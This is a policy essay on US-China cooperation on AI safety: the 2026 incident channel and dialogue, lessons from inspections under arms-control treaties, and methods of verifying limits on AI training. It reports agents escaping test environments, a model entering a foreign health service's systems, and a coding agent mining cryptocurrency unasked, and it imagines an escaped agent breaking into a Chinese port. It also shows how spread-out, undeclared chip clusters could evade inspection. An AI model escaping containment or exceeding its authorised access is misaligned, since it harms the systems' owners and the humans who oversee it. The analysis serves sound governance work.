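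In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached before the new dialogue. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results of the talks to be modest. The nuclear statement required no concession from either leader, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and it did not let either government check the other's command systems.

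The Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. The State Department also lost the post held by an official who had helped lead them. That spring, Chinese officials would have had no obvious American contact for reporting an AI accident.

### The trade negotiators take over

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. American officials hoped for at least one round devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington in September, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. They most wanted a joint working group whose members had both technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate.

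*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported in early September that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead a round of AI safety talks. After several delays, the two governments added AI to trade consultations between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the US side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

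Trump and Xi endorsed the channel a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' announcements. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the next exchange would come "by" November. China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in" November. Both governments said, in almost the same words, that they had agreed to establish the incident channel. Both also treated the conversation between Bessent and He as part of the dialogue by calling November's session the "next" exchange.

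Neither announcement defined an incident. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes a promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Given the events of 2001 and 2023, that promise deserves as much attention as the AI channel, because an AI accident that looked like an attack would soon involve the armed forces.

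Both governments had ideas for the November AI talks. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on a source involved in the Chinese negotiations. It said the two sides should agree on definitions of a serious risk and a severe loss of control, and settle which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what would follow if a government failed to report. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing models before release.

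Both agendas cover incidents, and the Chinese one is more specific about triggers. They conflict over who else should take part. Under the commentary's proposal, AI would be put into a broader framework and more countries would be heard. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

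*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account mentions neither the incident channel nor any agreement on military AI.

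Bessent gave more weight to the agreement on military AI, ranking it the next day among the trip's main achievements. He told CNBC that it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, AsiaOne reported, but in the same interview he described it as covering only "major" military actions. An air force that lets software choose targets for a small drone strike might comply with the narrower version but violate the broader one.

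| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| **September: dialogue** | Agreed to establish it; next exchange in November | Established; next exchange by November |
| **September: incident channel** | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it |
| **Shenzhen: human control** | Xi said AI should always remain under it | Bessent said both leaders agreed on it for military decisions |
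| **Shenzhen: military AI** | Not mentioned | Humans involved in "any" decision, or in "major" ones |

The two accounts of Shenzhen are compatible. Xi's phrase about human control could cover weapons, and in Lima he had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons. But a promise that only one side has published is a weak basis for a later complaint. If a Chinese drone attacked without human control, the United States could cite only its own treasury secretary's account, whereas Britain, when it accused China of stealing trade secrets in 2018, could quote a text that Beijing had signed.

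Trump also told the wider gathering of Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He was warm towards Xi personally, and Ng reported him saying that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but a channel has to keep working under other leaders too.

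### Did the November dialogue meet?

It is not clear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit, the two governments had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, in a photograph caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the exchange as set for November, without saying whether it had happened. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so he may count his conversations there as the promised exchange.

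EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel, what would trigger a message or what the receiver should do next. Bessent has led for the United States so far, with He as his counterpart. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, which is an advantage over the officials who met in Geneva. But a finance minister is an odd choice to handle urgent questions about an AI model that is out of control, and his presence ties the channel to tariff negotiations. If China stops answering during a trade dispute, as it did after the balloon incident, Washington may lose the AI channel as well.

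### The quarrel over copied models

The FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of distillation a little over two weeks before Xi's visit. Anthropic then alleged that some of the laboratories had routed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges as training data.

China's commerce ministry defended distillation as normal and threatened to retaliate if Washington penalised Chinese laboratories. The defence is partly right, since companies routinely use their large models to train smaller, cheaper ones, but it does not address the complaint that Chinese laboratories distilled someone else's model.

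Hopes for the September talks began to fade with the accusation, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The dispute also makes warnings harder to send. A helpful message about an escaped agent would explain how the model behaves and how it got past its safeguards, but American officials who suspect Chinese laboratories of copying would hesitate to describe either. Chinese officials might expect Washington to treat an admitted accident as grounds for more chip controls. Even so, the two governments agreed in principle on the channel less than three weeks after the accusation. The dispute may have a larger effect on the details, which neither government has published.

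### Scripts, ministries and the need for a fright

Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, blames China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy", which he thinks does not suit a new and changing subject. American veterans of the talks say Chinese participants often could only repeat prepared points. The Americans also found it hard to know whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI.

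Center's explanation fits the silence of 2001 well, but it comes from one side of the talks and leaves out the American turnover. Washington has moved responsibility for the subject from the White House and the State Department to the Treasury within two years, so a Chinese official could fairly complain that he does not know whom to negotiate with either. The article that quotes Center also reports that the 2024 talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. Better-briefed delegates would not have resolved that disagreement.

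Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan University, was pessimistic for another reason. Before the September summit, he expected a statement of principles, some separate steps by each country and perhaps more information sharing. He thought agreement on a concrete joint step was unlikely and "might also need some accident or crisis". The working group has not appeared, as he predicted, but he was partly wrong about the channel.

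History supports Jiang's view about accidents. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the naval agreement followed years of collisions. AI has already caused some alarming incidents. OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment, after which a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked. Neither incident became a crisis between China and the United States, so it remains untested whether either country's leader would answer the other in one.

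Academics and retired officials have kept talking in the meantime through track-two dialogues, which cannot bind either government. China wants more of these dialogues, and participants say they help prepare official talks. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies to the meetings. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

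### An escaped agent in a Chinese port

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in California, and the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the computers that schedule cranes at the port of Ningbo. A similar incident has already happened between friendly countries. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

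The company has to notice the escape and report it. Officials in Washington must then believe the company's account of what the agent did. They must also believe that warning Beijing will leave them better off than staying silent, since the engineers in Ningbo may not have noticed anything yet. If the officials expect Beijing to publish the warning as a confession or respond with its own attack, they will probably say nothing.

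If they do send the message, the duty officer in Beijing must believe that it is genuine and that the sender speaks for the US government. Named staff and regular test messages can establish both. Her superiors must then believe that the break-in was an accident, even though an American spy caught inside the port would also claim it was an accident.

Washington could help by listing the addresses the agent used, the time it got in and the accounts it created. The port's engineers could compare these with their own records within hours. Handing over such a list would ruin a real spying operation, so it would be stronger evidence than a vague apology that the intrusion was not espionage.

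Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose Beijing starts with a one-in-five belief that the break-in was an accident. If an honest government and a hostile one would both send a vague apology, the apology leaves that belief at one in five. Now suppose that an honest government would hand over the full list eight times out of ten, and a hostile one only once in ten. After receiving the list, Beijing should put the chance of an accident at

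(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3.

A two-thirds chance is still uncomfortable, but it may be enough for Beijing to disconnect the port's computers and refrain from retaliating. Chinese officials must also believe either that the Americans can stop the agent or that they themselves have been told enough to stop it.

If Chinese investigators then start probing the company's servers in California, American officials must believe that they are tracing the agent and not taking revenge. Beijing could explain this over the channel beforehand, but only if the security services had told its official their plans and his superiors had let him pass them on. Center's experience gives reason to doubt both conditions.

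Using the channel would be harder if the agent came from a company in Hangzhou and broke into a hospital in Ohio. China would have to trust the United States not to use the warning to justify further restrictions, and the events of autumn 2026 give it little reason for that trust. The United States would also have to believe that the Chinese official knew what the company had really done.

If a freely downloadable Chinese model escaped from a server somebody had rented in Frankfurt, Beijing and Washington might both be unaware of it. The German authorities would hold the evidence, but a hotline between Beijing and Washington would not include them. They could find a contact for each capital in the UN's directory for cyber incidents, but they would still need those contacts to respond.

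## Inspection and limited sharing as substitutes for trust

An incident channel gives a government only the other side's account of an event, while inspection lets it check the facts itself. Inspection also reduces the trust that an agreement needs, as the assurance game showed, if inspectors catch cheating early enough. The United States and the Soviet Union had little trust in each other when they agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile bases.

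### Counting missiles, 1988 to 2001

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their locations and dimensions, and military teams from each country then checked the other's list. In the first 60 days, from July 1988, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites. Together they recorded 7,681 listed items, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

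A team of inspectors flew to an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, which left little time to move a missile. Specialists had already measured a sample of each missile type, so inspectors could recognise a banned missile with a tape measure.

By May 1991 inspectors had watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Up to 30 inspectors also lived outside a missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked the vehicles that came out. Short-notice visits continued until 2001.

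The inspectors could visit only the sites on the lists. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they held Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, which Moscow had left off its list. Moscow said it had handed the missiles over before the treaty.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States raised concerns from at least 2013 that Russia was violating the treaty, and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the charge. Inspections had ended long before, so Washington had to rely on its own intelligence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The six-year gap between the first concerns and the withdrawal fits that complaint, and detecting a violation early does little good if the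 complying government doesn't act on it.

### Chemical weapons and a neutral inspector

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW staff carry out the inspections, so the United States does not have to admit Russian officers to its plants. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and Russia about 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stock, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide.

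That figure covers only what governments declared. This Is Beirut reported suspicions that some states keep secret reserves. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on a town in March 2017.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a "challenge inspection" at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and invites a similar demand in return. The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during an inspection. An AI company could hardly do the same, because the inspectors would be there to examine its computers.

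### Why proof costs secrets

Fear of cheating alone does not explain why governments so rarely limit their weapons, since an honest government could prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection itself creates a security risk. Inspectors who can see enough of a base to rule out a banned weapon will also see how well the base is defended. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to expose cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting government could gain by using what it learns against its partner.

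Their model puts the temptation to cheat in numbers. Suppose a government works on a banned weapon in secret for one period, at a cost of k. It succeeds with probability λ and then gains G. If it fails, the other government detects the attempt with probability τ. The deal is worth S to the two governments together, and the most that the honest one can offer for compliance is all of S. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a deal can hold if

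(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what the cheat expects to lose when the deal ends, either because the cheating succeeds or because it is exposed. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. If we invent values of λ = 0.1, G = 50, k = 1 and S = 10, τ must be at least one-third. Inspectors are unnecessary if satellites and spies already provide a one-in-three chance of detection. If that chance is only one in ten, inspectors have to make up the difference, and the deal will fail if what they learn would be too useful in an attack or an arms race.

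Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspection because spies could see hulls under construction. They could not limit aircraft this way because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspection would have helped, but British ministers feared it would reveal Britain's military weakness, the "bareness of the cupboard".

Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service, although it had given up its banned weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

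In the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet officers would have the same right in American factories. The final treaty limited where inspectors could go. A sensor could show whether a missile leaving the Votkinsk plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The INF case also suggests that the perceived danger to secrets depends partly on leaders' judgment. Soviet leaders accepted inspection after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding their own incompetence. A change of leadership may therefore matter as much as better sensors. Vaynman gives politics more weight in her later book, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

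### Three ways to check a training run

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. It is also hard to judge what goes on inside, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

One proposal is to count chips by tracking each one by serial number from the factory to its owner. Washington could learn from an honest Chinese count how well its export controls were working, and the count might expose smugglers who had evaded them. Chips made by China itself would need a separate register, and American officials would have to trust that it was accurate.

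Inspectors could visit data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses using cameras to detect whether anyone moves or tampers with chips, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit visits to the largest clusters to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still learn about a site's suppliers and security, and perhaps where it is vulnerable to sabotage.

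Neither method shows what the chips have computed. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The company would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the training it describes could have produced the snapshots. A full record would show a rival much of how the model was made, so the company would have to present it in some protected form.

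| Check | What it can establish | What a rival might learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many declared chips a country has, and where | Its total computing power and its shortages | Feasible for new sales; weak for smuggled or older chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Layout, suppliers, security and weak points | Feasible now, with the host's consent |
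| Records of computation | Whether a training run stayed within a limit | Model size and training methods, unless protected | Still largely research |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often replace them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) still described methods of verifying computation as nascent. Engineers may have made progress since, but a device that a hostile state will try to fool needs long testing by people who distrust its maker. No two rival governments appear to have tried such a system on each other.

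Chips that report their own location are closer to practical use but may be harder for China to accept. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed such tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there, which Nvidia denied existed. Beijing would probably want to help design any device that reported on its computers, and Washington would then worry about what Chinese engineers had put in it.

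### A limit on computing power, worked through

Suppose China and the United States agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model. That is ten times the level at which Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report a training run. Suppose also that a typical chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. In a day, one chip then performs

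0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Reaching the limit would take about 29 million chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need roughly 290 days, so it could not start and finish a forbidden run between two visits six months apart.

An inspector at this site can count the racks, check a sample of serial numbers and read the electricity meter. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses 140 megawatts at full load. She can infer from a steady reading at that level that the chips are heavily used, but not whether they are training one large model or serving millions of customers.

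An inspector checking a company's calculations needs the records of them. Suppose the company has divided these records into thousands of segments and given her a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered the segment. She picks 300 segments at random and has a computer that both governments trust repeat the calculations. If the company has falsified 1 per cent of the segments, she has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. She does not need to take the records home, but someone has to build the trusted computer.

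She would miss chips that nobody had declared. Another 100,000 of them, spread over ten sites, would use only 14 megawatts per site, an ordinary amount for a data centre. If the connections between them were good enough, the ten sites could together reach the limit in the same 290 days, while the declared site passed every inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that spreading training over many small clusters makes inspection harder, and suggests whistleblowers and records of chip ownership as better defences. Hiding 100,000 chips would involve many suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report it.

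The limit would also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given model to a third within a year, a company could use about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model the treaty was meant to prevent, and the inspector would correctly report that the company had complied.

### The nuclear laboratories, 1994 to 1999

Rivals can also reduce a danger by teaching each other how to handle it. In the 1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories tried this with their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, dates the programme to a State Department request in July 1994. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory until 1997 and helped to start the exchange, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that it grew out of more than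 a decade of visits between scientists.

Hecker had reason to think that Chinese warheads lacked some American safety features, such as a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point. He wanted to work on weapons safety and basic science, but the State Department allowed only work on non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, supervised by officials from six agencies. The main event was a week-long demonstration of ways to guard and account for nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998.

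That year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of American technology to China. Its five Republicans and four Democrats adopted their report unanimously, and the public version appeared in May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service. The report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. China's foreign ministry replied that it had "never stolen any nuclear secrets", as the Arms Control Association reported. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, China broke off relations with the laboratories, and the exchange ended.

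An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed the evidence for the US intelligence agencies that April. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and had probably used it to speed up its own designs, but had not simply copied American ones. The panel also advised Washington to assess the value of scientific contacts before ending them.

The evidence of spying is therefore good, but the evidence that the exchange was to blame is weak. The Chinese document that set off the warhead investigation was dated 1988, six years before the programme began, though something could have leaked during earlier visits. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* denies that contacts were uncontrolled and describes elaborate precautions. Hecker supports that account, perhaps without meaning to, when he complains that the bureaucracy was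 "stifling". According to Hecker, a critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues faulted the Cox Report for unwarranted conclusions.

During visits before the programme, Americans learned about the depth of China's test tunnels and the rock around them, which later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to the American Foreign Service Association. China gained expertise in guarding nuclear material, but nobody outside China knows how much of that expertise reached the military sites, where it mattered most.

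The Chinese scientists kept some things secret despite friendly contact. When Hecker visited their main weapons centre in October 1994, his hosts talked candidly about many subjects, but their organisation tested a nuclear device in the western desert that same week without his knowledge.

In 2004 Hecker tried to revive the exchange. A Chinese general wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Civilian work resumed, and before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities with radioactive material. The weapons scientists mostly stayed out of this work. The Cox Report had humiliated them too, because many Chinese people believed that their famous bomb-makers had copied the Americans.

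### Which AI safety work could rivals share?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues write that sharing was possible because the device was simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon. Hecker writes that China later asked for similar technology and the United States refused.

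Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety that resemble the lock. They examined four areas already proposed for cooperation and asked whether joint work on each might advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival an opening for sabotage. Their answers are judgements based on technical reasoning and past cases.

| Area | Improves dangerous AI | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
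|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Testing methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, appear safest to cooperate on because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Participants may therefore learn little from them, though a common definition would fill a gap in the new incident channel. Verification research is riskier because a rival who helps build a checking device could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

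Sharing testing methods is more delicate. To learn how much harm a model could do, testers look for ways to draw out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking also contain expert knowledge of those subjects. Scott Bessent's plan to exchange the best methods of testing models before release therefore falls in one of the two riskier areas. He could avoid much of the danger by starting with tests for ordinary faults, such as false answers.

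The study did not measure the benefits of cooperation, so it cannot show which area is worth the risk. Most of the researchers worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rate the dangers differently, especially in verification, where the system would probably include American chips and software.

### Shared words in Chinese and American documents

Safe subjects are of little use if the two governments do not care about them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company reports. Researchers who read both languages marked 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. They then graded the agreement between the Chinese and American documents on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their own disagreements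 by discussion. They did not calculate how often their separate judgements matched.

They found strong agreement on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, consulting many groups and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities and testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

China and the United States can use similar terms for different concerns about AI. A Chinese state think tank tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but it classed such information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order dealt with how much a model would add to a would-be attacker's abilities. A 2024 Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left them out.

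Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists. They would leave reliability to standards bodies. The advice to discuss testing seems to conflict with the warning about sharing tests, although Saad Siddiqui helped lead both studies. Officials can follow both if they agree on which results should cause alarm but keep their test questions to themselves.

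Much of the American side of the comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Chinese documents date from 2024 or earlier. Still, testing and incidents were on the agenda when Trump and Xi restarted official talks in 2026, so at least part of the common ground survived the change of president.

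### Track-two talks and the fear of spies

Much of the groundwork for these ideas came from track-two dialogues. The best documented of these on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. In 2023 the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing in 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI should cross, such as copying itself without permission or deceiving regulators. At a later meeting in Venice they called for research on verification, one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues later judged relatively safe.

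No government has adopted the red lines as binding rules, and nobody can say how much the meetings influenced official policy. The meetings' clearest product is a set of texts that prominent scientists in both countries signed. Officials can use the wording without admitting that it came from a rival.

American officials complain that China sends spies to such meetings, and the fear has some basis. In 2018 a US jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of passing secrets to a Chinese intelligence agent who had posed as a think-tank researcher. The case didn't involve AI dialogues, but it shows that an academic title can help a recruiter. American intelligence staff have also taken part in scientific exchanges, including, according to the American Foreign Service Association, visits to China's nuclear sites that a Chinese physicist arranged.

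A spy at a safety meeting can learn who works on what, who is short of money and who might welcome an invitation to Shanghai. Limiting discussion to published research protects technical secrets but does not stop a spy from learning these things. Briefing participants beforehand and asking them afterwards about unusual approaches would help more, though it may also deter some scientists from attending.
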